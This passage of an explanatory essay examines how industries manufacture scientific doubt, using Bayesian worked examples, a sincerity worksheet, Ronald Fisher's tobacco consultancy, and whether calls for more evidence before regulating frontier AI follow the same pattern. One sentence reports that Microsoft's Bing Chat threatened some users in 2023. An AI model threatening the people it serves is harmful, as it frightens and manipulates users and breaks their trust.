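| No | Yes | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.128 |
| No | No | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.024 |

The last column adds up to 0.656. Now the listener learns that obesity has in fact risen. The probability that drinks are a cause becomes the share of that total in the two rows where they are:

(0.216 + 0.288) / 0.656 ≈ 0.77

Next, good research convinces the listener that inactivity is a cause. Only the rows with inactivity remain, and the probability that drinks are a cause becomes:

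0.216 / (0.216 + 0.128) ≈ 0.63

The listener's belief that sugary drinks are to blame has dropped from 77% to 63%, even though nobody has said anything about the drinks. The rise in obesity had been evidence that they were to blame because something had to explain it. Once inactivity explains the rise, that evidence is much weaker, and the belief falls almost to its original 60%. Statisticians call this "explaining away". The listener is reasoning correctly, just as someone who wakes up sneezing and learns that the pollen count is high is right to worry less about having a cold.

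In another version of O'Connor and Freeborn's example, the listener already knows that people drink a lot of soda and exercise too little, but is unsure how much damage each does. At first the listener thinks sugary drinks alone would produce a rise in obesity 80% of the time. Research then makes inactivity look more harmful, while the listener's overall expectation of a rise in obesity stays the same. Because the listener now attributes more of the expected rise to inactivity, they must attribute less to drinks, and the 80% estimate falls to 50%.

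These results depend on how the causes combine. In the table, either cause is nearly enough alone, and adding the other only raises the chance from 80% to 90%. Suppose instead that each cause tripled the chance, from 10% to 30% with one and to 90% with both. The probability that drinks are to blame would then be 82% after the rise in obesity, and would stay at 82% after the listener learned about inactivity. Smoking and asbestos are closer to this second pattern, because together they raise the risk of lung cancer by more than the sum of their separate effects. Evidence against asbestos was therefore a poor reason to blame cigarettes less. A judge who hears about another cause should ask whether it competes with the first as an explanation or strengthens its effect.

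If the listener had learned that inactivity was not a cause, the probability that drinks were a cause would have risen to 92%. Honest research could have raised or lowered that probability, and before seeing it the listener had no reason to expect a shift in the company's favour. The company gets its advantage by choosing which question people hear about. It can look for another real cause that few people are thinking about and publicise it.

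### Distracting remedies and side effects

A company can also distract people with a remedy. The sugar industry promoted research on a vaccine against tooth decay, and cigarette companies sold filters. In O'Connor and Freeborn's example, a listener who sees tooth decay rising is 93% sure that sugar is responsible, but only 75% sure after coming to believe that an effective vaccine is in use. This form of distraction usually relies on a false or exaggerated claim, since a remedy that worked would remove the harm, so fact-checkers have a better chance of catching it.

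Another variant draws attention to a policy's side effects. Politicians backed by oil and gas interests have stressed that wind turbines kill birds, which is true. O'Connor and Freeborn give the climate benefit a value of 1 and the harm to birds a value of −1. With an 80% chance of the benefit and a 50% chance of the harm, wind power is worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If a listener learns that the chance of harm is really 90%, the value falls to −0.1, and wind power looks like a mistake.

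Talk of side effects misleads people mainly when it leaves out the side effects of the alternative. Harm to birds, for example, looks like a reason against wind power only to someone who forgets to ask what happens without it. In an earlier version of their paper, O'Connor and Freeborn put the chance of the climate benefit without wind power at 20%, and the chance of harm to birds without it at 50%. Not building turbines is therefore worth 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which is worse than building them. They note that fossil fuels harm birds much more seriously than turbines do.

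### Sharing only the results that suit

A campaign can also mislead people without changing the subject, using only real results. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a computer model of this. In the model, scientists compare an old treatment that works 50% of the time with a new one that works slightly more often, though they don't yet know that it is better. Policy makers, who start out sceptical of the new treatment, hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who reads all the studies and passes on, without altering them, only those in which the new treatment did badly.

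A small example shows how this works. Suppose the new treatment really succeeds 55% of the time, and a health minister thinks it equally likely that the true figure is 55% or 45%. Each success the minister hears about multiplies the odds in favour of 55% by 55/45, or 11/9, and each failure multiplies them by 9/11. Ten teams test the treatment on ten patients each and get these numbers of successes:

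3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8

The ten studies record 55 successes and 45 failures in total. A minister who sees all of them has 10 more successes than failures, so the odds that the treatment is better than the old one become (11/9)^10, or about 7.4, and the minister is 88% sure that it is. A propagandist reports the numbers correctly but passes on only the three studies with fewer than five successes. These contain 11 successes and 19 failures, so the odds become (9/11)^8, or about 0.2, and a minister who sees only these studies is 17% sure that the treatment is better.

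In the simulations, this was often enough to make policy makers nearly certain that the new treatment was worse, even though the scientists all came to believe, correctly, that it was better. Policy makers did better if they listened to more of the scientists, or if the difference between the treatments was larger.

Larger studies also protected policy makers from being misled. In the example, a study of ten patients has about a 26% chance of producing fewer than five successes, while a study of 1,000 has less than a 0.1% chance of producing fewer than 500. Weatherall and colleagues found that a propagandist who pays for research should therefore split it into the smallest studies possible and publish only the convenient ones. Adding scientists didn't always help, because if policy makers kept listening to the same number of them, the propagandist had more results to choose from that were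 misleading by chance.

Some of the propagandist's power in the model comes from repetition, because policy makers may count a study twice if they hear about it from two people. Weatherall and colleagues reran the simulations without this double counting and got similar results, though the propagandist was weaker. The simulated policy makers also take each result at face value, without considering why they are hearing about it. Real officials are often more suspicious, so the model probably exaggerates the danger for anyone who knows who sent the briefing.

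Selective sharing isn't always a sign of bad faith. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one study on each side in every round. This slowed the policy makers' acceptance of the better treatment, because equal coverage hid that most results favoured that treatment.

### Looking for what is missing

Checking claims one at a time can't catch these methods, because they mislead through what the speaker leaves out. A fact-checker would mark all three studies in the minister's briefing as accurate, along with most of the statements about exercise, asbestos or birds.

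A judge can often correct for an omission without seeing the missing material. Suppose the minister has read three studies that suggest the treatment is worse, and then learns that there were ten studies and that the sender passes on every one with fewer than five successes. The other seven must each have had at least five. A study is about 1.5 times as likely to have that result if the treatment is better (74%) than if it is worse (50%), so the seven together multiply the odds that it is better by about 16, from 0.2 to 3.3. The minister is now 77% sure that the treatment is better.

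The most useful questions about a set of studies are how many others exist and how the speaker chose these. Systematic reviews and trial registers can often give the number. For a claim about causes, a judge can look up the main known causes of the harm and check which ones the speaker leaves out. For a claim about side effects, the judge should ask what harm doing nothing could cause.

O'Connor and Freeborn suggest that the law could require Coca-Cola to mention the link between soda and diabetes whenever it publicises research on inactivity. They also suggest that a public body could collect industry's research money and decide which scientists receive it. They acknowledge that free speech protections make it difficult to regulate accurate statements, and that companies would try to influence the public body.

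Everyone leaves things out, though, and an exercise scientist will talk about exercise. So it is easy to accuse anyone who raises a different problem of distraction, as critics have done with people who warn that AI could cause human extinction. An omission is more suspicious if the speaker knows about the missing cause and profits from people's ignorance of it. Even then, readers should judge the funder separately from the scientists, many of whom may be doing good work for their own reasons.

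A direct question can help to tell a difference in emphasis from a false statement. An exercise scientist asked whether sugary drinks contribute to obesity can say yes and go back to talking about exercise. Barlow and colleagues report that one of the leading members of Coca-Cola's network instead said there was "virtually no compelling evidence" that they did. There was extensive evidence, so the statement was false, and a fact-checker could catch it.

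## Combining the indicators into a judgement

The five checks will usually give mixed results. A doubter may take industry money and use heated language but still propose a good test. People can easily remember only the results that fit their first impression, so it helps to record them all on a worksheet.

### The worksheet

Start by writing down one claim, one speaker and one date. Evidence that arrived after the date can show that the speaker was wrong, but not that they were insincere at the time. Then fill in each row:

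| Indicator | What to look for | Points to manufactured doubt | Points to sincerity | Usual innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency across audiences | Statements about the claim, sorted by audience | The speaker accepts the claim in private or in journals but doubts it in public | The speaker gives the same view even where it is costly | Different people wrote the statements, or there was no room for detail |
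| Response to new evidence | What the speaker said was missing, and what they said when it arrived | They keep the claim and ask for more each time | They concede a point or narrow the claim | The new study had a real flaw, or the speaker is stubborn |
| Funding and interests | Every tie, its date, and the answer it favours | The tie is hidden, or the sponsor controls the results | The view is older than the money, or goes against it | Most experts in the field have similar ties |
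| Willingness to settle the question | A named test, a date, and a result that would change the speaker's mind | They call for research that couldn't answer the question, or withhold data | They name a feasible test and help to get it done | No decisive test exists, or the speaker can't pay for one |
| Tactics and omissions | How the speaker chose the evidence, and what is missing | They bury unwelcome results, or repeat an error after a correction | They acknowledge the best contrary evidence when asked | Everybody selects, and angry people exaggerate |

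For each row, the judge estimates a likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 points to manufactured doubt and one below 1 points to sincerity. A row with no information gets a 1. These ratios are guesses, since nobody has coded a comparison group of honest speakers, so the difference between 3 and 3.5 isn't worth arguing over.

### Multiplying the ratios

Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, states the rule for combining evidence: when the sources are independent, multiply their likelihood ratios together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge starts with a 10% chance that a speaker is manufacturing doubt, which is odds of 1/9. The speaker tells different audiences different things (a ratio of 5), won't name any test (3) and has a funding tie (2). If these observations are independent, the new odds are:

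1/9 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 30/9 ≈ 3.3

That is a probability of about 77%.

The features are independent if, among sincere speakers, those with one feature are no more likely than the rest to have another, and the same holds among insincere speakers. This condition is hard to meet. A company spokesperson, for example, may have all three features because of the job. The employer pays the salary, the press office writes the public statements, and the lawyers forbid any promise to concede.

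So the judge should ask how much each observation adds to the ones already counted. If almost everyone who addresses both a boardroom and the newspapers has a funding tie, sincere or not, the tie adds nothing and its ratio is 1 instead of 2. If the ratio for refusing to name a test drops from 3 to 1.6 for similar reasons, the three observations have a combined ratio of 5 × 1.6 × 1 = 8. The odds become 8/9, a probability of about 47%.

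The same facts can make manufactured doubt look likely or slightly less likely than not, depending on how much they overlap. A cautious judge can count the strongest observation in full and shrink the likelihood ratios of the others towards 1.

The starting probability that the doubt is manufactured should be higher for a spokesperson whose firm faces a ban than for a neighbour who read something online. But a judge who starts higher because industry pays the speaker has already counted the funding tie and shouldn't count it again in the worksheet.

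### Why many of those flagged will be honest

Suppose someone turns the worksheet into a checklist and applies it to 1,000 doubters, of whom 100 are insincere. The checklist flags 80% of the insincere doubters (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the sincere ones (its specificity). These numbers are again invented, and rather generous. The checklist would flag 80 insincere doubters and 90 sincere ones (10% of 900), so more than half of the 170 people flagged would be sincere.

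Of the 170 people flagged, 80 (47%) are insincere. This matches the last example because the judge again started with a 10% probability of insincerity, and a flag is eight times as common among the insincere (80%) as among the sincere (10%).

A checklist like this is much more reliable when it doesn't flag someone than when it does. Only 20 of the 830 people it doesn't flag are insincere, or about 2%. The reliability of a flag also depends heavily on who is being judged. About 7% of the flags would be right if 10 of the 1,000 doubters were insincere, compared with 89% if 500 were. A checklist that works well on the spokespeople of a threatened industry could therefore do a lot of damage if used on ordinary scientists or members of the public.

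A second check helps if it goes wrong for different reasons than the first. If it were equally accurate and independent of the first, it would flag 64 of the 80 insincere people already flagged but only 9 of the 90 sincere ones, so 88% of those flagged twice would be insincere. A second check would help much less if both checks reacted to industry funding.

### Ronald Fisher's case against the cigarette theory

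The statistician Ronald Fisher is hard to judge with the worksheet. He helped to found modern statistics and the mathematical theory of evolution, and he smoked a pipe. From 1957 until his death in 1962, he disputed that smoking caused lung cancer, and he consulted for the tobacco industry throughout.

Fisher (1958), in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, accepted that cigarette smokers got more lung cancer but denied that this showed smoking caused it. In an experiment, researchers can assign treatments at random, so that nothing about the subjects determines who gets which. But nobody could order a thousand teenagers to smoke thirty cigarettes a day and forbid another thousand to smoke at all. Without random assignment, two other explanations remained possible. The early stages of cancer might irritate the lungs and lead people to smoke for comfort. Or, as Fisher thought more likely,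 the same genes might make people prone both to smoking and to lung cancer.

Fisher had some data from twins. *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959), a pamphlet of his letters and lectures, reports that only 12 of 51 pairs of identical twins in Germany had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 non-identical pairs. When a magazine columnist objected that identical twins might copy each other, Fisher replied with British data on identical twins, mostly female. Of the 27 pairs separated at or soon after birth, 4 had different habits, as did 5 of the 26 pairs who grew up together.

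Fisher's best evidence concerned inhaling. If smoke in the lungs causes cancer, people who inhale should get cancer more often. But in Doll and Hill's first survey, the men with lung cancer were less likely to say they inhaled than the other patients were. Fisher calculated that if inhaling made no difference, about 445 of the inhalers would have been cancer patients, but only 399 were. With some sarcasm, he asked why the researchers hadn't announced that inhaling prevents cancer. He also complained that when they went on to survey 40,000 doctors, who would surely have known what the word meant, they left the question out.

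Finally, Fisher pointed out that lung cancer was increasing faster in men than in women, although smoking had increased much more among women.

### The replies

In *The smoking gun of eugenics*, the evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould (1991) notes that the twin data concern only half of the genetic theory, since they suggest that genes influence smoking but not that those genes cause cancer. We would expect much the same data if cigarettes were deadly, so their likelihood ratio is near 1. Gould also complains that Fisher hardly considered whether families bring up identical twins to be alike. This is unfair, because Fisher's data on separated twins addressed that question.

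The strongest reply of the time came from Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, published in 1959 and reprinted in 2009. They argued that the difference in risk was too large for a hidden common cause to explain. Suppose smoking is harmless, and a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by r. If a share s of smokers and a smaller share n of non-smokers carry the gene, the risk for smokers divided by the risk for non-smokers is:

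(1 + s(r − 1)) / (1 + n(r − 1))

However much a gene raises the risk of lung cancer, it can't multiply smokers' risk relative to non-smokers' by more than the ratio of its frequency in the two groups. A gene that raised the risk twentyfold, carried by 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, would make smokers' risk only 3.4 times as high. The real figure was about nine, so the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. For heavy smokers the figure was about sixty, so if even 2% of non-smokers had the gene, more than 100% of heavy smokers would need it. This didn't strictly refute Fisher's genetic explanation, since a gene that was extremely rare among non-smokers could still fit, but nobody could suggest one.

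Another reply to the genetic theory was that lung cancer had become common within a few decades, faster than a population's genes change. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, this argument did most to discredit the theory in the 1950s. Fisher answered that the difference between smokers and non-smokers needn't have the same cause as the rise over time. That is logically correct, but he then needed two explanations where his opponents needed one. A direct test in 1996 compared identical twins of whom only one smoked, and found more lung cancer among the smokers.

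The inhaling result was harder to answer. Doll and Hill suspected that patients had misunderstood the question, but random misunderstanding would tend to hide a link, not reverse it. Cook (1980), in *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a more sympathetic account of Fisher's part in the dispute, calls the result a "seemingly absurd aspect" of the data. The women in the survey did not share the pattern, since 22 of the 41 smokers with cancer inhaled, compared with 11 of the 28 without. Fisher reasonably set the women aside as too few. Gould reports that later studies found a strong link between inhaling and cancer, and that lung cancer in women later rose steeply. Fisher thought the disease might take fifteen years to develop, so he could have foreseen that women who had recently started smoking would not be ill yet.

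By 1957 an American study group had declared the link between smoking and cancer proved "beyond a reasonable doubt", according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. But some scientists in the 1950s still wanted laboratory evidence, as the historian Allan Brandt conceded decades later while testifying against the tobacco companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trial Focuses on History of Smoking-Cancer Link*. So an informed person could sincerely have doubted the link in 1957, though doing so was becoming difficult by 1959.

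### Fisher's ties and other motives

Fisher became a paid consultant to the Tobacco Manufacturers' Standing Committee in 1956, a year before his first letters on the subject appeared. He said he wouldn't sell his soul for the pittance they paid him. The tie was publicly known, because a British minister mentioned it in Parliament two days after the first of those letters (Hansard, 1957). But neither the preface nor the author's note in the 1959 pamphlet mentions it, though the note calls the pamphlet a "fair-minded assessment".

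Fisher also reportedly said, shortly before he died, that he had defended tobacco "for the money". An Oxford scholar recalls this in a book by the historian Robert Proctor, which a reader quotes in a comment on the blog post *"How to Lie with Statistics" guy worked for the tobacco industry* (2012). The claim deserves little weight because it is one man's memory of a conversation, passed on privately many years later. A written record would be powerful evidence. Proctor himself suspects that Fisher was naive rather than deceitful, according to another post on the same blog, *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022).

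Fisher had other reasons to resist the conclusion. Gould stresses Fisher's lifelong preference for genetic explanations of human behaviour, which also made him a eugenicist. Stolley, in *When Genius Errs* (1991), adds that Fisher liked smoking, disliked mass health campaigns, and got attention from lecturing on the subject after he retired. Any of these could bias someone who sincerely believed what he said.

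### Why the indicators disagree

Here is one way of filling in the worksheet for Fisher in 1959. The ratios are invented:

| Indicator | Evidence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency across audiences | He took the same line in journals and lectures, and there are no private files to compare | 1 |
| Response to new evidence | Stolley finds him unwilling to examine all the data | 1.5 |
| Funding and interests | He was a paid consultant, which was public but missing from his pamphlet | 3 |
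| Willingness to settle the question | He named two feasible studies and obtained data for one | 1/3 |
| Tactics and omissions | He called health warnings "propaganda" and was uncritical of data he liked, but he published where experts could answer | 1.5 |

Together these indicators have a likelihood ratio of 2.25. With a prior probability of 10%, the odds that Fisher was manufacturing doubt would be 1 to 4, or a 20% chance.

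The fourth row does the most to keep the figure low. Fisher asked for a proper study of inhaling and said that if it found no link with lung cancer, or a negative one, people would have to reject the simple theory that smoke causes the disease. That result would defeat his opponents, but he also wrote that a much higher rate of inhaling among cancer patients would have been "powerful confirmation" of their theory. The tobacco manufacturers had good reason to avoid a study that could confirm it, so a hired advocate would have been wiser to ask for research into something vaguer.

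The unfavourable rows are mostly signs of bias, and a biased person can still be sincere. One would expect heated language and a weakness for convenient data from a stubborn, pipe-smoking geneticist, whether or not the industry paid him. Fisher was probably sincere, though he was wrong and judged the evidence much less impartially than he told others to.

Like Fisher, Darrell Huff, the journalist who wrote *How to Lie with Statistics*, took money from the tobacco industry and argued that correlation isn't causation. In 1965, a year after the Surgeon General's report, he illustrated the point to Congress with Dutch families who have both more children and more storks on the roof. He then worked on a book for the industry, and a Tobacco Institute executive complained that the draft needed drastic editing before it would meet "the needs of our industry". Huff may have believed what he said.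 But several of his ratios should be higher than Fisher's, because he made the argument later, against stronger evidence, and his sponsor judged the manuscript by its usefulness.

A dishonest campaign can also make use of a sincere doubt. Hall (2005), in *Will Nicotine Genetics and a Nicotine Vaccine Prevent Cigarette Smoking*, notes that the tobacco industry used Fisher's genetic theory to argue that cigarettes did not cause lung cancer. A judgement about Fisher's sincerity therefore doesn't settle whether the companies that quoted him were sincere, so Fisher and the companies need separate worksheets.

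### What a verdict licenses

How sure a judge needs to be that someone is dishonest depends on what the judge means to do. The same reasoning applies to banning a chemical. If publicly accusing an honest scientist does nine times as much harm as failing to accuse a dishonest one, an accusation is justified only when the probability of dishonesty is above 90%. Asking a speaker to disclose their funding does an honest person very little harm. If failing to ask a dishonest speaker does nine times as much harm as asking an honest one, it is worth asking when that probability is above 10%.

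At 20%, Fisher's readers could reasonably have asked him to disclose his consultancy in his pamphlet and looked for statisticians with no tie to either side. They could also have checked his reasons but given little weight to his assurance that the question was open, without concluding that it was settled.

Even 99% confidence that a doubt was manufactured doesn't justify ignoring the argument for it. Whether a hidden gene could explain smokers' ninefold risk of lung cancer doesn't depend on who suggested it. Zwahlen calls this the most difficult objection Cornfield and colleagues faced, and they answered it by calculating how common the hidden factor would have to be. Epidemiologists have since developed many more methods for estimating the effect an unmeasured factor could have. If journals had refused to discuss the idea because industry consultants liked it, the case against cigarettes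 would have been weaker.

Once someone has answered an argument, a reader who meets it again can point to that answer and doesn't need to start over unless the speaker adds something new.

### Whether to expose manufactured dissent

Leuschner, who proposed the four conditions for detrimental dissent with Biddle, has since argued that scientists and philosophers should publicly reveal manufactured dissent. She grants that people are right to worry about disqualifying honest dissenters, but argues that otherwise nobody can identify the dissent that holds back knowledge or protect scientific and public debate from it.

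The simplest objection to exposing dubious research is that it may not work. De Melo-Martín points out that criticising such research also spreads it and takes up scientists' time. Critics have described the funding and faults of climate scepticism for years, yet many people still misjudge how far scientists agree. The warning is fair, but the public might have been even more confused if the critics had kept quiet. She concedes that if scientists ignored such research, well-funded campaigners would spread it unopposed.

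Exposing manufactured doubt can also discourage honest research. If a label can damage a career, a careful scientist may avoid any question whose answer might please an industry. Outsiders are most at risk because they have fewer colleagues to vouch for them.

Wrongly accusing people of manufacturing doubt can also damage trust. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some commentators called scientists who questioned lockdowns or school closures "merchants of doubt", a phrase historians had applied to the tobacco campaign. The disease was new and the evidence was changing by the month. People who shared those doubts, and knew they were sincere, had reason to trust the accusers less the next time. De Melo-Martín adds that many disputes which look like confusion about science are really about values. She cites a survey in which 77% of Germans called climate change a global emergency, but only 44% fully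 agreed that each person is responsible for behaving in a climate-friendly way. It would be wrong and insulting to tell people who hold the first view but not the second that a campaign has fooled them.

These objections count mostly against labels. In *Science Denial*, Contessa (2025) argues that the term covers several things that people confuse, and "manufactured doubt" could easily become confused in the same way. Publishing the facts can often achieve Leuschner's aim. Readers can check a statement such as "The sponsors had the final say on the study's methods", and the accused can answer it. Calling someone "a merchant of doubt" gives readers a conclusion and leaves an innocent person with nothing specific to rebut. Where the evidence is as good as it was in the American tobacco case, a plain accusation is also justified.

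### How the procedure goes wrong

The ratios are guesses, so a judge can choose ones that give the answer they want. Someone who disliked Fisher might choose 2 for his response to evidence, 5 for the funding, 1 for the proposed studies and 2 for the tactics. The product is 20, which makes the chance that he was insincere 69% instead of 20%. An admirer might choose 1, 2, 1/4 and 1 for the same indicators, which makes the chance 5%. Neither set of numbers is absurd, so a report on Fisher should give this range along with the 20%.

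People also tend to fill in the worksheet only for their opponents. Almost anyone who has worked on a controversial subject for years has some funding tie and has written a few intemperate sentences, so someone who checks only one side will nearly always find something to hold against it.

Missing documents can be mistaken for evidence of either sincerity or concealment. The European Environment Agency notes that most industries have never had to open their files as the tobacco companies did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that damaging papers emerge in time for only 5% of doubt campaigns and never for sincere doubters. Their absence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95, which would lower a 47% suspicion of manufactured doubt only to about 46%. A clean record is almost no evidence of sincerity unless investigators have read the files. The absence of documents also isn't a sign that the speaker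 is hiding something.

Blind scoring guards against some of this. One person collects the statements and removes the names, the employers and, where possible, the subject, so that "cigarettes" becomes "product A". Two others write down what would count as a high or low ratio in each row, then score the statements separately. Only the collector scores the funding row, since it can't be done blind. If the scorers disagree widely, the judge should report the disagreement instead of averaging their scores. Famous cases are hard to disguise, and most readers would recognise Fisher even with his name removed.

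Two-sided scoring works even then, with the judge filling in the same worksheet for the speaker's main opponents and using the same definitions. Fisher's opponents would have had some marks against them. The *British Medical Journal* had called for "all the modern devices of publicity" against smoking, the American Cancer Society was paying for research, and Doll and Hill had dropped an awkward question. But they had also withdrawn their early claim that pipes and cigars were as closely linked to cancer as cigarettes were. Fisher himself recalled that Hill was at first unwilling to say that causation had been proved. Their study of doctors could also have contradicted their view. They did clearly better than Fisher on the second row of the worksheet, which covers how people respond to new evidence.

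## Testing arguments that the evidence is too thin to regulate frontier AI

By the late 1960s, a tobacco company that called the link with cancer unproven was contradicting most of the scientists who had studied it. Experts haven't reached a consensus on whether frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) could cause a catastrophe, so doubt alone is weak evidence that someone is insincere. Suppose 95% of an industry's spokespeople would express doubt whatever the evidence. If only 5% of sincere experts share the doubt, a spokesperson is 19 times as likely as a sincere expert to express it. If 60% of them share it, the ratio is about 1.6.

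In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asking them to estimate the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity died within five years. For the period up to 2100, the median answer was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Two sincere experts could therefore give very different answers just because they disagree about the speed of progress. The medians also don't show how much the forecasts vary. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the same panel's earlier forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

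Other surveys seem to point in opposite directions, partly because they ask different questions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in mid-2024 to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, but the other 97% may still have thought it was serious, since they could name only one worry. Another 4% named alignment and control, and 11% named malicious use. The final sample was only about 4% of the people invited.

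At the other extreme, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions. The figure came from a study of 272 experts. The researchers' own summary, *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, defines a catastrophic outcome as one that kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion, so a computer failure that cost that much but killed nobody would qualify.

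Experts agree much more about some of AI's other harms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) summarises an international review by 96 experts, which found clear evidence of harm from scams, bias, unreliable answers and violations of privacy. The review found that evidence on AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control over AI was growing but still unclear. Denying that AI systems can be biased is therefore closer to the tobacco companies' position than doubting that AI will kill a tenth of humanity is.

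A lack of consensus also makes a doubt campaign easier to run. In 2018, Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, warned that large companies developing AI could exploit the honest scepticism that already existed, because regulation might lose them money. He thought this scepticism might last a long time because the technology was unprecedented. But he found no advertising campaigns and only hints that anyone was using the doubts politically. For example, some AI researchers seemed to be playing down grand predictions to protect their field's reputation and funding.

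### The parallel with "deny and delay"

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. The industries promoted biased science and told the media that there wasn't enough evidence to act. Casper and colleagues fear that calls for "evidence-based AI policy" could have the same effect, whatever the people making them intend.

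They give several reasons why evidence of danger might be missing even if the danger is real. Companies that regulation would affect do much of the research and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, the company worked on the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory. And a system can work well until it fails disastrously, as the space shuttle Challenger did after nine successful launches.

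These are good reasons not to treat a lack of evidence as proof of safety. They don't show that AI companies deny in public what they accept in private, as the tobacco companies did. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) makes much the same case as Casper and colleagues but points out that some leading figures in AI publicise its risks.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their AI systems, for example by banning the release of a model that fails a safety test. Process rules govern how developers work, mostly by requiring documentation. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they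 think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. Say that an AI catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. A strict limit on releases would halve the chance of it and cost 25 units. If p is the chance of catastrophe without any rule, the limit is worth having when:

p × 0.5 × 1,000 > 25, or p > 5%

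A reporting rule would reduce the chance by only a fiftieth but cost 0.1 units. It is worth having when:

p × 0.02 × 1,000 > 0.1, or p > 0.5%

Two people who put the risk at 2% and 10% would disagree about the limit on releases, but both should want the reporting rule. A person who opposes the limit because the evidence is too thin can show that they mean it by supporting the reporting rule. If they oppose the rule too, they need a different argument, such as that reporting would cost far more than its supporters think.

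Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures for gathering evidence:

- A public institute would study AI risks and evaluate systems.
- Developers would register their frontier models and document nine things in all, counting the registration itself. The others are each model's basic features and intended uses, the company's own risk assessments, independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, monitoring after release, security, computing resources and shutdown procedures.
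- The government would receive these documents in full and the public would get redacted copies. Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors.
- Developers would label AI-generated content and report serious incidents promptly, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

By one count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures as of February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted only one, a governance institute.

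Casper and colleagues expect companies to object to the burden, and reply that the biggest developers have already promised to take some of the most demanding of the 15 measures. That reply is less help to smaller companies. The paper calls the downside of registration "practically negligible", which is plausible for a form that a company fills in once. Independent risk assessments could cost a lot more, and letting courts compare companies' documents would increase the risk of losing a lawsuit. An honest critic could support registration and incident reports but oppose some of the other measures, so anyone judging a critic's sincerity should consider the full set of measures the critic supports and not expect agreement with all 15.

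Another objection is that the documents might lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy say they want. This answer is good, and it also explains why a company's support for these measures is informative, since a company that expected the evidence to be damaging would have a financial reason to oppose collecting it.

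### A quiz with three quotations

To illustrate the parallel, Casper and colleagues print three quotations with the subject removed and ask readers which is about AI. A cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965 wanted "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In a 2024 letter about AI, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress worried about a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". In a 1990 paper on climate change, Fred Singer called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

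The difficulty of telling the quotations apart is weak evidence that the speakers had similar motives. Honest people also ask for more evidence before drastic action, so the wording is about as likely to come from a sincere speaker as an insincere one. Casper and colleagues also picked quotations that sounded alike. Someone could make an equally difficult quiz using quotations from critics who asked for more evidence and turned out to be right.

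Removing the subject also hides how strong the evidence was at the time, which is what a judge most needs to know. The doctor testified a year after the Surgeon General's report. Singer wrote in 1990, when doubt about the human contribution to warming was still reasonable by the cut-off that Supran and Oreskes used for ExxonMobil. Lofgren and her colleagues wrote about risks that experts still disagree about. Casper and colleagues warn readers not to jump to conclusions from quotations out of context.

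### Martin Casado on marginal risk

Martin Casado is a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He was a prominent opponent of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of large AI models to test them and reduce the risk of catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, argues that lawmakers should focus on "marginal risk", meaning a new class of risk that existing policy can't handle. Early internet worms posed such a risk, and governments had to adapt. But decades of law already apply to every new computer system, and some attempts to add more, such as requiring backdoors in encryption, might have weakened security. He also points to false alarms. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had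 since been used for years with little effect on security. People also feared that deepfakes would skew the 2024 US presidential election, but Casado had seen no meaningful example of this.

The argument is a serious one, because a badly designed law can do harm and a regulator should know what problem it is solving. The false alarms are less persuasive, because GPT-2 was a weak model and its harmlessness is weak evidence about systems that can do much more. Casado also applies two standards of evidence. He says that the marginal risks of AI are still mostly "research questions and hypotheticals", but also that AI "appears to be tremendously safe". If researchers haven't yet worked out the risks, it is too early to call AI either dangerous or safe.

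Martin Casado's firm invests in AI companies, and he is open about his interest. Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, quotes him at a conference: "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" He said he should have a voice in the debate but not lead it. His disclosed tie is a reason to check his reasoning, but it isn't a sign of bad faith.

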